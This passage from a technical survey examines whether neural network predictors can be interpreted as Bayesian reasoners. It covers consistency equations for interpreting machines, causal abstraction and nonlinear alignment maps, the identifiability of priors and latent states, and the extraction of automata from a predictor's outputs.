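The embedding equation treats the inputs as a single batch, whereas a predictor reads them in sequence and updates as it goes. *Interpreting Dynamical Systems as Bayesian Reasoners* (Virgo, Biehl and McGregor, 2021) gives a definition for systems that change over time. The definition starts with a machine, which has a set of possible states and a rule for how each input changes the state. An observer supplies a model, which gives the probability of each input under each value of a hidden variable, and an interpretation map, which assigns a probability distribution over the hidden variable to each state of the machine.

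The interpretation counts only if it satisfies a consistency equation. Suppose that the machine is in state y, receives input s and moves to state y′. Write ψ(h | y) for the belief that the map assigns to the hidden value h in state y, and φ(s | h) for the model's probability of input s. Then, for every h,

ψ(h | y′) = ψ(h | y) φ(s | h) ÷ Σ ψ(h′ | y) φ(s | h′),

with the sum running over all hidden values h′. In other words, the machine's own dynamics must carry it to the state whose assigned belief is the Bayesian update of the old one. If the model gives an input zero probability, Bayes' rule has no answer, and the definition allows any belief afterwards. A more general version covers Bayesian filtering, in which the hidden variable can change between inputs.

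One example is a machine that receives a stream of +1s and −1s and stores only their running sum, k. The observer considers two hypotheses, that each input is +1 with probability 3/4 or that it is +1 with probability 1/4. The interpretation map assigns the first hypothesis probability 1/(1 + 3⁻ᵏ), which is 1/2 at k = 0. An input of +1 moves the machine to k = 1, where the probability is 3/4, and another moves it to k = 2, where it is 9/10. A −1 then brings it back to 3/4. Bayes' rule gives the same numbers, because each +1 triples the odds of the first hypothesis and each −1 divides them by three.

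The definition refers only to the machine's internal dynamics, so the beliefs can be consistent but false, for example when the inputs come from a source with no fixed probability. The definition also allows several interpretations of the same machine. Virgo and colleagues describe a machine that counts the two inputs separately, as the coin program does. Under one consistent interpretation, the machine has a distribution over every possible coin bias. Under another, its distribution covers only the biases 3/4 and 1/4 and depends only on the difference between the counts. A predictor's outputs can help to choose between interpretations. After one head, the two-bias model gives another head a probability of 0.625, while the coin program outputs 2/3, which matches the flat prior over all biases.

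Some machines have no informative interpretation. If noise can move a finite machine from any state to any other, whatever the input, then every state must have the same belief. This holds even if most of those moves are extremely unlikely, because the equation depends on which moves are possible, not how probable they are. A deterministic neural network avoids this problem, but a noisy cell may not.

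### The internal model principle

In control theory, the internal model principle states that, under certain assumptions, a controller that can hold a system on target despite outside disturbances must contain a model of whatever causes them. Here, one system models another if there is a map from the other system's states onto its own that is consistent with how both systems change over time. This definition does not involve probabilities.

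Suppose a disturbance cycles through four phases, cooling a room in phases 1 and 3 and warming it in phases 2 and 4. A controller that alternates between heating and cooling can cancel it. If we map phases 1 and 3 to "heating" and phases 2 and 4 to "cooling", moving the disturbance forward one phase always matches one switch of the controller.

Baltieri, Biehl and colleagues (2025), in *A Bayesian Interpretation of the Internal Model Principle*, prove that every such model also yields a Bayesian filtering interpretation. They read the map backwards, from the controller's state to the phases consistent with it. When the controller is heating, its belief is that the phase is 1 or 3, and one step later that it is 2 or 4. This formally links the two notions of a model and gives a way to infer something like belief from good performance.

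However, these beliefs are only sets of possibilities, without probabilities. The beliefs of different controller states never overlap, whereas the coin program's posteriors after six heads and after seven both cover every bias between 0 and 1. The updates also ignore observations, because the proof assumes that the controller stops reacting to the system once it is on target. Baltieri and colleagues point out that a controller that must keep correcting for noise violates this assumption. Any predictor that learns from its observations also violates it.

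*A "Good Regulator Theorem" for Embodied Agents* (Virgo, Biehl and colleagues, 2025) proves a later theorem that avoids these assumptions. It applies to any agent that can keep itself and its environment within a set of acceptable states. An observer can always interpret such an agent as having beliefs about its environment that it updates in response to its senses. But the observer chooses the acceptable states, different choices can give different beliefs, and the beliefs may be trivial. The paper therefore treats the model as something the observer imposes on the system, although real patterns in the system's behaviour determine which interpretations are possible.

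### When every system contains every model

If an observer can choose the map freely, almost any system may turn out to contain almost any model. Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, trace this worry to arguments that the philosophers Hilary Putnam and John Searle made about computation in general. Suppose a rock passes through a series of physical states during an afternoon. Someone could label the rock's first state with the first state of a program, its second with the second, and so on, and then claim that the rock had run the program.

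The consistency equation rules out some such labellings but not all. A tape recorder that stores every coin flip in order ends up in a different state after each history. For any prior and likelihoods, we can therefore compute the posterior after each history and assign it to the corresponding state. This interpretation satisfies the consistency equation, so the recorder contains every Bayesian model of the flips, even though we do all the inference when we construct the interpretation. The equation is more restrictive for machines that discard some of the history. The coin program reaches the same state after heads-then-tails as after tails-then-heads, so any consistent model that gives both histories nonzero probability must assign them the same posterior.

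Transformers resemble the tape recorder in this respect. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder et al., 2025) shows that if a transformer has random weights and computes with unlimited precision, its activations at every layer almost certainly determine its input. For any Bayesian model of the input, there is therefore a function that maps the untrained transformer's activations to the correct posteriors.

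One might also require the states to cause the outputs in the way the model describes. Researchers test this with interchange interventions, which copy part of a computation's state from one run into another. Suppose we run the coin program on ten flips with seven heads, and replace its count of heads with the count from a ten-flip run with two heads. The forecast should fall from 8/12 to 3/12. An algorithm is a causal abstraction of a network if interventions on the algorithm's variables and on the matching parts of the network have matching effects. Trained networks usually spread each variable over many neurons, so researchers first apply an alignment map, an invertible change of coordinates, and then swap some of the new coordinates.

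Sutter and colleagues proved that this requirement is also empty if the alignment map can be any invertible function. Their theorem covers any algorithm and any network that meet five conditions:

- The set of possible inputs is finite or countable.
- The activations at each layer determine the input.
- At each layer, some pattern of activations produces each possible output.
- The network is large enough for the algorithm's variables to fit into it in the right order.
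- The network gives the right answers on the task.

Under these conditions, some alignment map makes the algorithm a perfect abstraction of the network, at least for interventions that use values arising from real inputs. Roughly, the map can identify the input from the activations, compute the answer the algorithm would give, and select activations that produce it.

Their experiments show that such maps can be learned in practice, even for networks that cannot do the task. In one experiment, Pythia language models with 31 million to 410 million parameters had to complete sentences such as "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to". Only the larger models learned the task. The algorithm had one internal variable, the order of the names. With nonlinear alignment maps, the algorithm's predictions were right for 100% of interventions on models with random weights.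 With linear maps, accuracy came close to 100% only once the 410-million-parameter model had been fully trained, and it roughly followed the model's own performance during training.

With a flexible enough map, someone looking for a posterior inside a network could conclude that an untrained network is tracking the bias of a coin, and even successful interventions would not reveal the mistake.

The usual remedy is to allow only linear maps. Sutter and colleagues recommend this if there is reason to think the network encodes the relevant variables linearly. Otherwise, they see no principled way to balance a map's accuracy against its complexity. They cite strong evidence that networks encode some concepts nonlinearly. Geiger and colleagues agree that small networks can do this, but say nobody has found a causal variable with a nonlinear representation in a pretrained large language model.

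The restriction to linear maps is also ambiguous for beliefs. In the machine that stores a running sum, the log odds are k log 3, which is linear in k, but the probability 1/(1 + 3⁻ᵏ) is not. A researcher using linear maps could therefore find the log odds but miss the probability.

Other proposals restrict the maps in different ways. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) requires linear maps of bounded size in both directions, so that a map cannot greatly amplify a faint signal. The paper also notes that several alignment maps can exist for the same pair of models. *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (2026) uses a stricter form of causal abstraction that gives each of the algorithm's variables its own block of the network's variables. Separate blocks alone do not solve the problem, because Sutter and colleagues' maps also produce them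 after the change of coordinates.

Geiger and colleagues accept the permissive definition but say that not every algorithm it admits explains the network's behaviour. They think a good explanation should predict what the system does on new inputs and after further training. They cite work in which researchers used linear maps to find the variables behind a price comparison, and could then better predict how the model would handle variants, such as prices in another currency.

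Sutter and colleagues' results support this test, provided the new inputs differ enough. Their maps worked on new examples of the same kind, even for random networks, but failed when the test sentences used names that had not appeared in training. A researcher who claims to have found a posterior over coin biases should therefore fit the map on some histories and test it on histories of a different kind, such as much longer ones.

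### Behaving like a Bayesian and computing a posterior

A network could also behave exactly like a Bayesian without computing a posterior. The psychologist Thomas Griffiths and colleagues use a scheme from the vision scientist David Marr to explain how Bayesian and neural network descriptions of the same system can both be useful. Marr distinguished the problem a system solves and its ideal solution (the computational level) from the procedure it follows (the algorithmic level) and the physical parts that carry out the procedure (the implementation level). Griffiths and colleagues place Bayesian models at the computational level and neural networks at the other two. A Bayesian model can therefore be a good account of what a network achieves without specifying how the network does it.

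When GPT-4, a language model from 2023, counted letters, it was more likely to be right if the answer was 30 than if it was 29. The number 30 appears more than four times as often in ordinary text, so a Bayesian would give it a higher prior. This analysis helps predict GPT-4's errors, but it is not evidence that GPT-4 stores a prior over numbers and multiplies it by a likelihood.

Griffiths and colleagues argue that the Bayesian ideal is a useful starting point even for a system that fits no prior, because systematic departures from it may reflect limited computing resources. This is reasonable advice for generating hypotheses, but it provides only a weak test of whether a network is Bayesian unless researchers specify the limits in advance, because they could otherwise attribute any departure to those limits.

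Research on the intentional stance has a similar division. *Formalising the intentional stance 1* (2024) describes interpretation maps, which assign beliefs to internal states, and notes that consistent maps exist under fairly weak conditions and are not unique. *Formalising the intentional stance 2* (2025) interprets only a system's external behaviour. This second approach can show that a system behaves as if it had certain beliefs, but it cannot distinguish two systems that behave identically.

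Interventions can sometimes distinguish a computation that contains a Bayesian model from one that only reproduces the model's forecasts. For example, if we add one to the coin program's count of heads, every later forecast changes as if the coin had landed heads once more. If we change one entry in the lookup table that reproduces the program's forecasts for the first ten flips, only the forecast for that history changes. The program reuses a summary of the evidence, which is also why it can forecast the thousandth flip.

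The program stores only two counts, and an observer needs a map to turn them into a posterior. Whether the program computes the posterior depends on how much of the computation we allow the map to do. For most purposes, it is more useful to ask whether the counts control the forecasts as the posterior would.

### What is still missing

No trained network is likely to satisfy these definitions exactly, and researchers have not agreed on what counts as an approximate match. Virgo, Biehl and McGregor expected approximate filtering to have its own consistency equation, but did not provide one. Geiger and colleagues point out that causal abstraction already has approximate versions. These versions do not settle whether a simple model with some errors explains a network better than a complicated model that fits perfectly.

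A small change to the running-sum machine shows why closeness is hard to define. Suppose the machine cannot count above 20 or below −20. If it receives another +1 at 20, its state stays the same, so its belief must too, and the two-hypothesis model fails the consistency equation. This seems too strict, because the exact update would change the belief by less than one part in a billion. But if the machine receives a hundred +1s followed by twenty −1s, it ends at zero, where its belief is 1/2, while the exact sum is 80 and the correct belief is almost certainty. An approximate definition would have to specify which histories matter, how large an error can be at each step, and how far errors may build up.

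The other missing tool is a way to search a large network for a model that nobody has guessed. Checking the embedding equation for 20 on-off sensors involves 2²⁰ conditions, or about a million, and a language model has far more possible inputs than anyone could check. Wentworth suggests testing pieces of a computation, but researchers would then have to choose the pieces. Distributed alignment search, which Sutter and colleagues adapted, can test a proposed Bayesian model by using gradient descent to find an alignment map. But the researcher must first supply the algorithm, including its variables, and decide how many coordinates each variable gets.

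## How many Bayesian models fit the same predictions

Even a perfect search for Bayesian models could return more than one, because different priors and likelihoods can produce the same outputs. One sensor is enough to show this. Suppose a system reports log odds of +2 for an earthquake when the sensor fires and −1 when it stays quiet, and that we accept these numbers as posterior log odds (with natural logarithms). Write c for the prior log odds, a for the probability that the sensor fires during an earthquake, and b for the probability that it fires at other times. Bayes' rule gives two equations for these three unknowns:

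- c + log(a/b) = 2
- c + log[(1 − a)/(1 − b)] = −1

For every c strictly between −1 and 2, they have the solution

a = (e² − e¹⁻ᶜ)/(e² − e⁻¹) and b = (eᶜ − e⁻¹)/(e² − e⁻¹).

A prior probability of 50% (c = 0) gives the seismologist's sensor, which fires in 67% of earthquakes and 9% of quiet periods. A prior of 73% (c = 1) gives a sensor with rates of 91% and 33%. The prior is therefore not identifiable from these outputs, which only restrict it to a range. It must lie between the posteriors it can lead to, because it is an average of them.

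More sensors make the range wider. If ten such sensors err independently and the system adds up their scores, any prior log odds between −10 and 20 will fit, because we can shift each sensor's evidence by a constant and adjust the prior to offset the total shift.

With one sensor, the probability the system assigns to the sensor firing would be enough to determine the system's prior for an earthquake. A probability of 38% implies a prior of 50%, and 76% implies a prior of 73%. A predictor does give forecasts like these, but it doesn't give log odds for an earthquake, because none of its outputs refers to one. A single forecast that the sensor will fire with probability 38% reveals nothing about any latent variable. Recovery becomes possible when many observations depend on the same latent variable.

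### Sequences with a unique prior

The most favourable case is an infinite exchangeable sequence, a random sequence whose probability does not change when its order is shuffled. By de Finetti's theorem, every such sequence of zeros and ones behaves like flips of a coin whose bias is drawn from a prior. Only one prior fits, because the bias equals the long-run fraction of ones, so the distribution over sequences determines the distribution of the bias. Aswadi and colleagues rely on this fact to recover priors from a transformer's outputs.

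For the coin-flip program, we can work out the prior by hand. A coin of bias θ produces m ones in a row with probability θᵐ, so a mixture of coins produces them with a probability equal to the average of θᵐ under the prior. This average is the prior's m-th moment. Multiplying the program's forecasts gives

1/2 × 2/3 × 3/4 × … × m/(m + 1) = 1/(m + 1).

The average of θᵐ under the flat prior is also 1/(m + 1). The moments of a distribution between 0 and 1 determine it, so no other prior fits the predictions.

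The theorem fails for finite sequences in two ways. First, a prior may not exist. Suppose an urn holds one white and one black ball and we draw both. White-then-black is as likely as black-then-white, so the sequence is exchangeable. But the two draws never match, whereas under any mixture of coins they would match with probability at least 1/2.

Second, the prior may not be unique, because forecasts over a given number of flips depend on only that many of the prior's moments. For example, a prior that puts equal probability on two biases, 0.211 and 0.789, has the same first three moments as the flat prior, so the two give identical forecasts for the first three flips, whatever the outcomes. Their forecasts first differ on the fourth flip. After three heads, the two-bias prior gives another head a probability of 0.778, while the flat prior gives it 0.8. A prior with only six biases can match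 the flat prior's forecasts exactly over ten flips. Ortega and colleagues trained their network on sequences of that length, so the two priors would have given the same training loss.

An extra assumption can make the prior unique. If we assume at most two biases, three flips are enough to determine the prior, because it then has only three unknowns (two biases and one weight). With at most K biases, 2K − 1 flips are enough. However, the answer is unique even when the assumption is false. For example, someone who applied the two-bias assumption to the coin program's first three forecasts would conclude that the program's prior contains two biases.

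Recovering the prior also requires full probability distributions, because different priors can give the same best guess. Aswadi and colleagues illustrate this with a regression problem that has two unknown coefficients and one observation, which suggests that the coefficients add up to about 1. They compare a bell-shaped prior with a spike-and-slab prior, which expects many coefficients to be zero or close to it. Under both priors, the posterior average is 0.5 for each coefficient, so the best guess for their difference is zero. But the forecast distribution for that difference has one peak under the bell-shaped prior and two under the spike-and-slab prior.

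Text is not exchangeable, because word order matters. Persi Diaconis and David Freedman extended de Finetti's theorem to sequences in which each symbol may depend on the one before. Their version requires that the probability of a sequence depend only on its first symbol and on how many times each transition from one symbol to the next occurs. For example, 0100 and 0010 must be equally likely, because both start with 0 and contain one transition from 0 to 0, one from 0 to 1 and one from 1 to 0. If every symbol also recurs forever, the source is a mixture of Markov chains, each with a fixed table of transition probabilities. The table is the latent variable, and its prior is unique because the long-run transition frequencies determine the table.

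The recurrence condition is necessary. A source that always produces 0, 0 and then endless 1s satisfies the condition on transitions, because no other sequence has the same first symbol and the same transition counts. But no mixture of Markov chains could produce this sequence with certainty. A chain that stays at 0 with probability q begins 0, 0, 1 with probability at most q(1 − q), which never exceeds 1/4. The symbol 0 appears only twice, so there is no long-run frequency for what follows it.

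### Hidden states and predictive states

A hidden Markov model moves at random between states that the observer can't see, unlike those of an ordinary Markov chain, and emits symbols with probabilities that depend on the state. More than one such model can generally produce the same distribution of symbol sequences. For example, a model with a single state can emit 0 or 1 with equal probability. Another model has two states, one that always emits 0 and one that always emits 1, and picks either state with equal probability after each symbol. Both produce fair coin flips, although in the second model the hidden state determines each flip before it appears.

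The predictive states, however, are unique. Two histories belong to the same predictive state if they give the same probabilities for every possible future. This definition depends only on forecasts, so every machine that generates the same process has the same predictive states. Fair coin flips have just one, because no history changes the forecast. The second machine therefore has more hidden states than predictive states.

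The number of predictive states can also be much larger than the number of hidden states. For example, suppose a machine has two hidden states, A and B. In A it always emits 1, then stays or moves to B with equal probability. In B it either emits 1 and stays or emits 0 and returns to A, again with equal probability. An observer who sees a 0 knows that the machine is now in A. After k further 1s, the observer's belief state (the posterior distribution over the hidden states) gives B a probability of k/(k + 1). The probability that the next symbol is 0 is half of this, so it rises from 0 to 1/4, 1/3, 3/8 and so on as the run of 1s grows, and never repeats. The two hidden states therefore produce infinitely many predictive states.

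An observer who cannot see the hidden state has to track how likely each state is, and even with two states, there are infinitely many possible degrees of uncertainty. There are fewer predictive states than hidden states when the hidden states differ in ways that past symbols do not help to predict. For example, with the two-state machine for fair flips, the observer's belief always stays at 50–50.

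Rosas, Boyd and Baltieri (2025) studied this problem in *AI in a vat* to build simulated worlds that take little compute to run and can be used to test AI agents. An agent knows the world only through its actions and the outcomes it observes, so many world models are indistinguishable to it, and a designer can choose the most convenient one. Their framework covers agents that act, and reduces to hidden Markov models when the agent only observes, as a predictor does.

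The predictive states provably form the smallest model whose state contains only information from the past. Suppose two observers start from different hidden machines that generate the same process. Each computes belief states and merges those that give the same predictions. Both end up with the same predictive states, apart from the names. Because a predictor has only the past, its predictive states capture everything that could improve its forecasts.

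There is no equally simple result for hidden machines in general. Rosas and colleagues show that merging hidden states that behave identically may not produce the smallest machine. In the two-state machine for fair flips, the states can't be merged because they emit different symbols, yet a one-state machine also generates fair flips. A state can also be redundant without matching any other. If the probability of every future from state C is the average of its probabilities from A and B, we can remove C and send the machine to A or B with equal probability instead. Rosas and colleagues know of no general algorithm that builds the smallest machine, and researchers have not fully solved the problem even for hidden Markov models.

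Allowing negative "probabilities" removes this difficulty. Suppose the probability of every future from state D equals its probability from A plus its probability from C minus its probability from B. D is then redundant, but replacing it means entering B with a probability of −1. Rosas and colleagues call models that permit such numbers generalised transducers, and show that simple linear algebra can always remove this kind of redundancy from them. The resulting model gives correct probabilities for the observations, but nobody can simulate its hidden states or say what it would mean to be in one. They conclude that designers must trade efficiency against interpretability. Someone recovering a predictor's hidden model faces the same choice, since the most compact model that fits may have no states a person could understand.

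### Latent factors

Image researchers often hope to recover separate latent variables for properties such as size and colour. Suppose an image generator draws z₁, which controls size, and z₂, which controls colour, independently from the same bell curve centred at zero. The variables (z₁ + z₂)/√2 and (z₁ − z₂)/√2 are also independent and follow the same bell curve, so a generator based on them can produce exactly the same distribution of images. But changing either of these new variables changes both size and colour.

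Locatello, Bauer and colleagues (2018) proved in *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* that this problem is general. For any prior with two or more independent continuous factors, infinitely many alternative sets of factors have the same prior and produce the same data, and each alternative factor depends on all of the original ones. The data alone therefore cannot identify the real set. Identifying it also requires assumptions about which models to consider, to narrow the choice, and about the data, so that the chosen model matches the real source.

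They also tested whether existing methods work anyway, perhaps because of helpful unstated assumptions. They trained more than 12,000 models with six methods on seven data sets. Random starting points and tuning settings mattered more than the choice of method, and the researchers found no reliable way to pick out the good models without knowing the true factors.

Independent factors can be recovered from observations that mix them linearly, provided the factors don't follow bell curves. Two independent bell curves form a round cloud of points, which looks the same after any rotation. Two independent uniform variables form a square, and its sides show the directions of the original axes. Ruling out bell curves isn't enough if the mixture can be nonlinear, because the theorem of Locatello and colleagues also covers uniform variables. Researchers who allow nonlinear mixtures therefore usually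 add information, such as labels for some of the factors or known relations between successive video frames.

*From Reasoning Traces to Reusable Modules* (2026) considers text produced by several layers of discrete latent concepts. It proves that, under a condition on the model's parameters, the distribution of the text determines the concepts at every level, up to the names of their values. The proof first uses patterns of statistical dependence to identify which observed variables share a concept. It then recovers the concept's values by merging all the configurations that lead to the same predictions, much as one merges histories to find predictive states, and repeats this for the next layer up. The uniqueness result assumes that the text came from such a hierarchy, which someone with only the trained predictor would have to justify separately.

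### Next-token predictors

The way language models compute next-token probabilities makes part of their internal state identifiable. The final layer turns the context x into a vector f(x), and each token y (a word or word fragment) has a vector g(y). The probability that y comes next is proportional to exp(f(x) · g(y)). Marconato, Lachapelle and colleagues (2024), in *All or None*, worked out exactly when two models of this form give the same probabilities.

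In the simplest case, a model meets a diversity condition: its context vectors and the differences between its token vectors each span the whole space. If two such models have the same number of dimensions and give the same probabilities, their context vectors differ only by an invertible linear map, which can rotate or stretch the space but not bend it. The condition is easy to meet when a model has many more tokens than dimensions, as GPT-2 does with its vocabulary of about 50,000.

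If the condition fails, only the parts of the vectors that affect the output are fixed, and the rest can vary. *Predictive Latents for Autoregressive Language Models* (2026) points out that a model can therefore forecast tokens perfectly while its internal state drifts in directions that don't affect the output layer's predictions. So good forecasts don't show that the state will stay accurate when the model runs on its own internal states instead of on text.

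The theorem explains why some patterns recur in every model with the same outputs. For example, researchers often find that the difference between the vectors for "easy" and "easiest" is parallel to the difference between those for "lucky" and "luckiest". Under the diversity condition, either every equivalent model has this pattern or none does. But Marconato and colleagues deliberately avoid assuming any unobserved variables, so their result fixes a representation but does not determine what prior or likelihoods it stands for.

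Liu, Gong and colleagues (2025), in *I Predict Therefore I Am*, do make this connection. They assume that discrete latent concepts c generate both the context and the next token, and derive

f(x) ≈ A · [log P(c | x)] + b,

where the brackets contain the log posterior probability of every possible combination of concepts, A is a matrix and b is a constant vector. If this holds, the final layer of a language model contains something close to a Bayesian posterior in linear form.

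The result requires several assumptions besides diversity. The strongest is that the context and next token together almost determine the concepts. This seems doubtful in some of the cases where a posterior would be most interesting, because text often leaves a writer's intention or tone unclear. Liu and colleagues also assume that the probabilities of the concepts change only slightly from one token to another within a suitable set of tokens, and that these changes do not become extreme once the context is known.

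Even if the equation holds, researchers may not be able to solve it for the posterior. Twenty yes-or-no concepts have 2²⁰ combinations, or about a million, while f(x) typically has only thousands of dimensions, so many different posteriors would give the same vector. *Concept Component Analysis* (2026) derives a version in which the vector mixes the log posteriors of individual concepts, which would reduce the million unknowns to 40. But in both versions, the researcher has to assume that the concepts generated the text, and the equation does not identify those concepts.

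These theorems also compare models with exactly equal outputs, but the outputs of two trained networks are at best nearly equal. Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues (2025) proved in *When Does Closeness in Distribution Imply Representational Similarity?* that two models can have an arbitrarily small KL divergence while no linear map relates their representations. This can happen because KL divergence gives little weight to improbable tokens. Suppose one model gives two unlikely tokens probabilities of one in a million and one in a billion, and another model swaps them. The divergence is only about 0.00001 bits, but the natural log of the ratio between the two probabilities changes from 6.9 to −6.9, and the models' representations must differ enough to produce that change.

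Nielsen and colleagues found the same problem in image classifiers trained on CIFAR-10, a standard data set. The classifiers performed similarly well but sometimes had very different representations. They defined a stricter measure of the distance between models, based on how log probabilities vary, and proved that two models close by this measure must have similar representations. In experiments on artificial data, wider networks tended to be closer by this measure. Low log loss is therefore not enough to apply the uniqueness theorems to a trained network. One would also have to check its probabilities for unlikely tokens.

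### Separating prior, noise and loss

Psychologists faced a similar problem when they tried to infer people's priors from their behaviour. In a typical experiment, a person sees a moving dot and estimates its speed. A Bayesian account of the estimate has a prior over speeds, a likelihood that describes the noise in the person's senses, and a loss function that measures how bad each error is. If someone consistently guesses too low, they might expect slow speeds, or they might be trying especially hard to avoid overestimates.

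*A Framework for Testing Identifiability of Bayesian Models of Perception* (Acerbi, Ma and Vijayakumar, 2014) states the ambiguity exactly. The person chooses the estimate that minimises the average of prior × likelihood × loss over all possible speeds. If we multiply the prior, likelihood and loss each by its own function of speed, and the three functions multiply to a constant, the chosen estimate stays the same. A researcher can remove the ambiguity by assuming a particular kind of sensory noise, imposing a loss function by paying people according to their errors, or measuring one of the components in a separate experiment.

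They used simulations to find which experiments would recover the prior. In one, an observer reproduced time intervals of about 0.5 to 1.2 seconds. The basic design recovered the prior poorly because sensory noise and hand-movement noise had similar effects. Doubling the number of trials for one range of intervals helped only slightly, but measuring the movement noise separately mostly solved the problem. In a second simulation, about speed, they recovered the prior fairly reliably without either change.

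*Identifiability of Bayesian models of perception* (Hahn, Wang and Wei, 2026) proves more general results for losses that grow as the error to some power p. Experiments that use only one low level of sensory noise can't separate the effects of the prior from those of p. Suppose a person's senses carry four times as much Fisher information about vertical lines as about diagonal ones. Someone with a flat prior and p = 2 then behaves almost exactly like someone with p = 4 and a prior that is twice as high for vertical lines as for diagonal ones.

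Experimenters can usually resolve this ambiguity by varying the noise, for example by showing the lines for different lengths of time. Different combinations of prior and loss usually predict different changes in the errors, so data from several noise levels identify almost all models in this family. The exceptions are mathematically rare but include a common model of how people judge time intervals. For these exceptions, Hahn and colleagues suggest changing the range of stimuli until the person's prior or sensory encoding adapts.

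A predictor reports probabilities instead of choosing an estimate, so its outputs do not depend on an unknown loss function in this way. The ambiguity does apply to an AI system that outputs only decisions. Recovering such a system's prior requires knowing or assuming its loss, or testing the system under conditions that separate the effects of the prior from those of the loss.

### What access to the weights adds

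Someone with a network's weights can examine how it computes its forecasts, which can distinguish between models that produce the same forecasts. Two networks could make identical forecasts for ten coin flips, one by counting heads and tails and the other by storing the posterior probabilities of the six biases that match the flat prior over ten flips. If a researcher set one of the six stored probabilities to zero early in a sequence, the second network's later forecasts would change as if that bias had been ruled out. No change to the first network's counts would have the same effect. A third network might use a lookup table instead of either model.

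Even with access to the weights, we cannot tell some equivalent models apart. In the machine with states A and B, one network could store k, the number of 1s since the last 0, while another stores the probability of B, which is k/(k + 1). Each number determines the other, so every intervention on the first network has a counterpart in the second. Whether a network counts 1s or tracks a hidden state depends on the coordinates we use to describe it. For the two machines that produce fair coin flips, the weights contain no evidence of which one a network learned, because a Bayesian observer's belief about the hidden state never changes.

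Virgo and colleagues leave open the possibility that when a machine has several consistent interpretations, wider context could settle which is correct. For instance, a designer may have intended one of them, or evolution may have selected for it. A network's training data could provide some of this context, although the six-bias example shows that several models may fit the data equally well.

No theorem yet establishes when a network's weights determine just one of the Bayesian models that fit its outputs. Marconato and colleagues' result covers the network's final layer but not latent variables. Liu and colleagues' result includes latent variables, but its main assumptions are about how the text arose, which nobody can check by looking at the weights. A theorem that filled this gap would have to restrict the ways of translating internal states into beliefs, and show that training leads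 to a network for which only one model satisfies the restriction.

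## Algorithms that build an explicit model by querying the predictor

Some algorithms run the predictor on chosen sequences and use the resulting probabilities to build an explicit machine that makes nearly the same forecasts. Unlike tests for a particular Bayesian model, they don't require someone to propose the model first.

### The Hankel matrix

Most of these methods are based on the Hankel matrix, an infinite table with a row for every possible history and a column for every possible future. Each entry is the probability of the history followed by the future. Anyone who can run the predictor can compute any entry by multiplying its forecasts.

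Suppose a source picks one of two coins with equal probability, one with bias 0.2 and one with bias 0.8, and flips it forever. A run of m ones then has probability ½(0.2ᵐ + 0.8ᵐ). The corner of the table for runs of ones is:

| History | Future: none | Future: 1 | Future: 11 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 0.5 | 0.34 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.34 | 0.26 |
| 11 | 0.34 | 0.26 | 0.2056 |

The third row equals the second row minus 0.16 times the first. Every other row in the infinite table, including those for histories with zeros, is also a combination of the first two. The table's rank, which is its number of independent rows, is therefore two. *In-Context Learning Before Specialisation* covers the general case of documents whose words are independent given a hidden topic.

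In that case, as this 2026 paper shows, the rank is at most the number of topics.

The table is enough to recover the whole Bayesian model for the two coins if we assume that the source is a mixture of coins. The rule linking the rows corresponds to the equation x² = x − 0.16, whose solutions, 0.2 and 0.8, are the two biases. A run of one has probability 0.5, so each coin must have a prior probability of 1/2.

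A 1961 theorem by Marcel-Paul Schützenberger implies that the table's rank is also the number of states in the smallest weighted automaton that can reproduce the table. An automaton with d states keeps a list of d numbers. Each time it reads a symbol, it multiplies the list by that symbol's fixed matrix, and a weighted sum of the list gives the probability of the sequence so far. *From Transformers to Weighted Automata* (Agarwal, Faizi and colleagues, 2026) builds on Schützenberger's theorem.

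An automaton for the two coins can start with the state (0.5, 0.5). A one multiplies the first number by 0.2 and the second by 0.8, while a zero multiplies them by 0.8 and 0.2. If the first flip is a one, the state becomes (0.1, 0.4), and its sum, 0.5, is the probability that the first flip is a one. Rescaling the state to sum to 1 gives (0.2, 0.8), the posterior over the two coins.

The coin-flip program is harder to capture. It gives i ones followed by j ones a probability of 1/(i + j + 1), so the first row for runs of ones begins 1, 1/2, 1/3, the second begins 1/2, 1/3, 1/4, and so on. None of these rows is a combination of finitely many others, so the rank is infinite. For sequences of exactly ten flips, a linear machine needs 6 dimensions, which matches the six biases that can replace the flat prior. For 1,000 flips it needs 501, although the program keeps only two counts.

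An approximation can be much smaller. Singular values measure how much each further dimension contributes to a table. For the five-by-five corner of this table, they are about 1.57, 0.21, 0.011, 0.0003 and 0.000003. Three dimensions therefore capture almost everything in that corner, but one could not tell from a three-dimensional machine that the program's implicit prior covers a continuum of biases.

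Agarwal and colleagues describe a standard way to extract an automaton by linear algebra:

1. Choose a maximum length and fill in the table for all histories and futures up to that length.
2. Find the best approximation of rank r, by keeping the r largest singular values.
3. For each symbol, fill in another table in which that symbol comes between the history and the future.
4. Compare each of these tables with the original to obtain the symbol's matrix.

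If the table's rank is r, the automaton is exact up to the chosen length. Otherwise, the error depends on what the approximation left out. The obstacle is the table's size. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, it needs 2.5 billion rows for two-token histories alone. Agarwal and colleagues apply the method to one-layer transformers in theory, but they have not tried it on a real one because it would take too much computation.

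### Choosing which rows to fill in

An algorithm can avoid most of this work if it finds the few rows that matter. Dana Angluin's L* algorithm (1987) does this for automata that accept or reject strings. It keeps a small table of whether the target accepts each history followed by each of several endings. It treats histories with identical rows as the same state and proposes the resulting automaton. A teacher then either confirms the proposal or supplies a string that the automaton misclassifies, in which case the algorithm enlarges the table to account for that string.

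Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav (2017), in *Extracting Automata from Recurrent Neural Networks Using Queries and Counterexamples*, used a trained recurrent network as the teacher for L*. The network can classify any string, but it can't confirm that an automaton is right about all of them. The researchers therefore built a second, coarser automaton by grouping the network's internal states into clusters, starting with just one. When the two automata classified a string differently, the researchers ran the network on it. If the network's classification differed from the L* automaton's, the string was a counterexample. Otherwise the clusters were too coarse, and the researchers split one.

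Every state in the final automaton reflects a real difference in how the network treats some inputs. But even if the two automata agree completely, both could differ from the network. For some networks, the process took too long or produced more than 30,000 states, so the researchers limited time and size.

Their method still found errors that ordinary testing had missed. Some networks had perfect accuracy on both training and test data for simple artificial languages, but the extraction quickly turned up strings that they misclassified. Finding such errors is one of the main things people want from a recovered model. But these automata contain no probabilities, so they can't express a prior or a posterior. In 2019 the same researchers published a version for networks that predict the next symbol.

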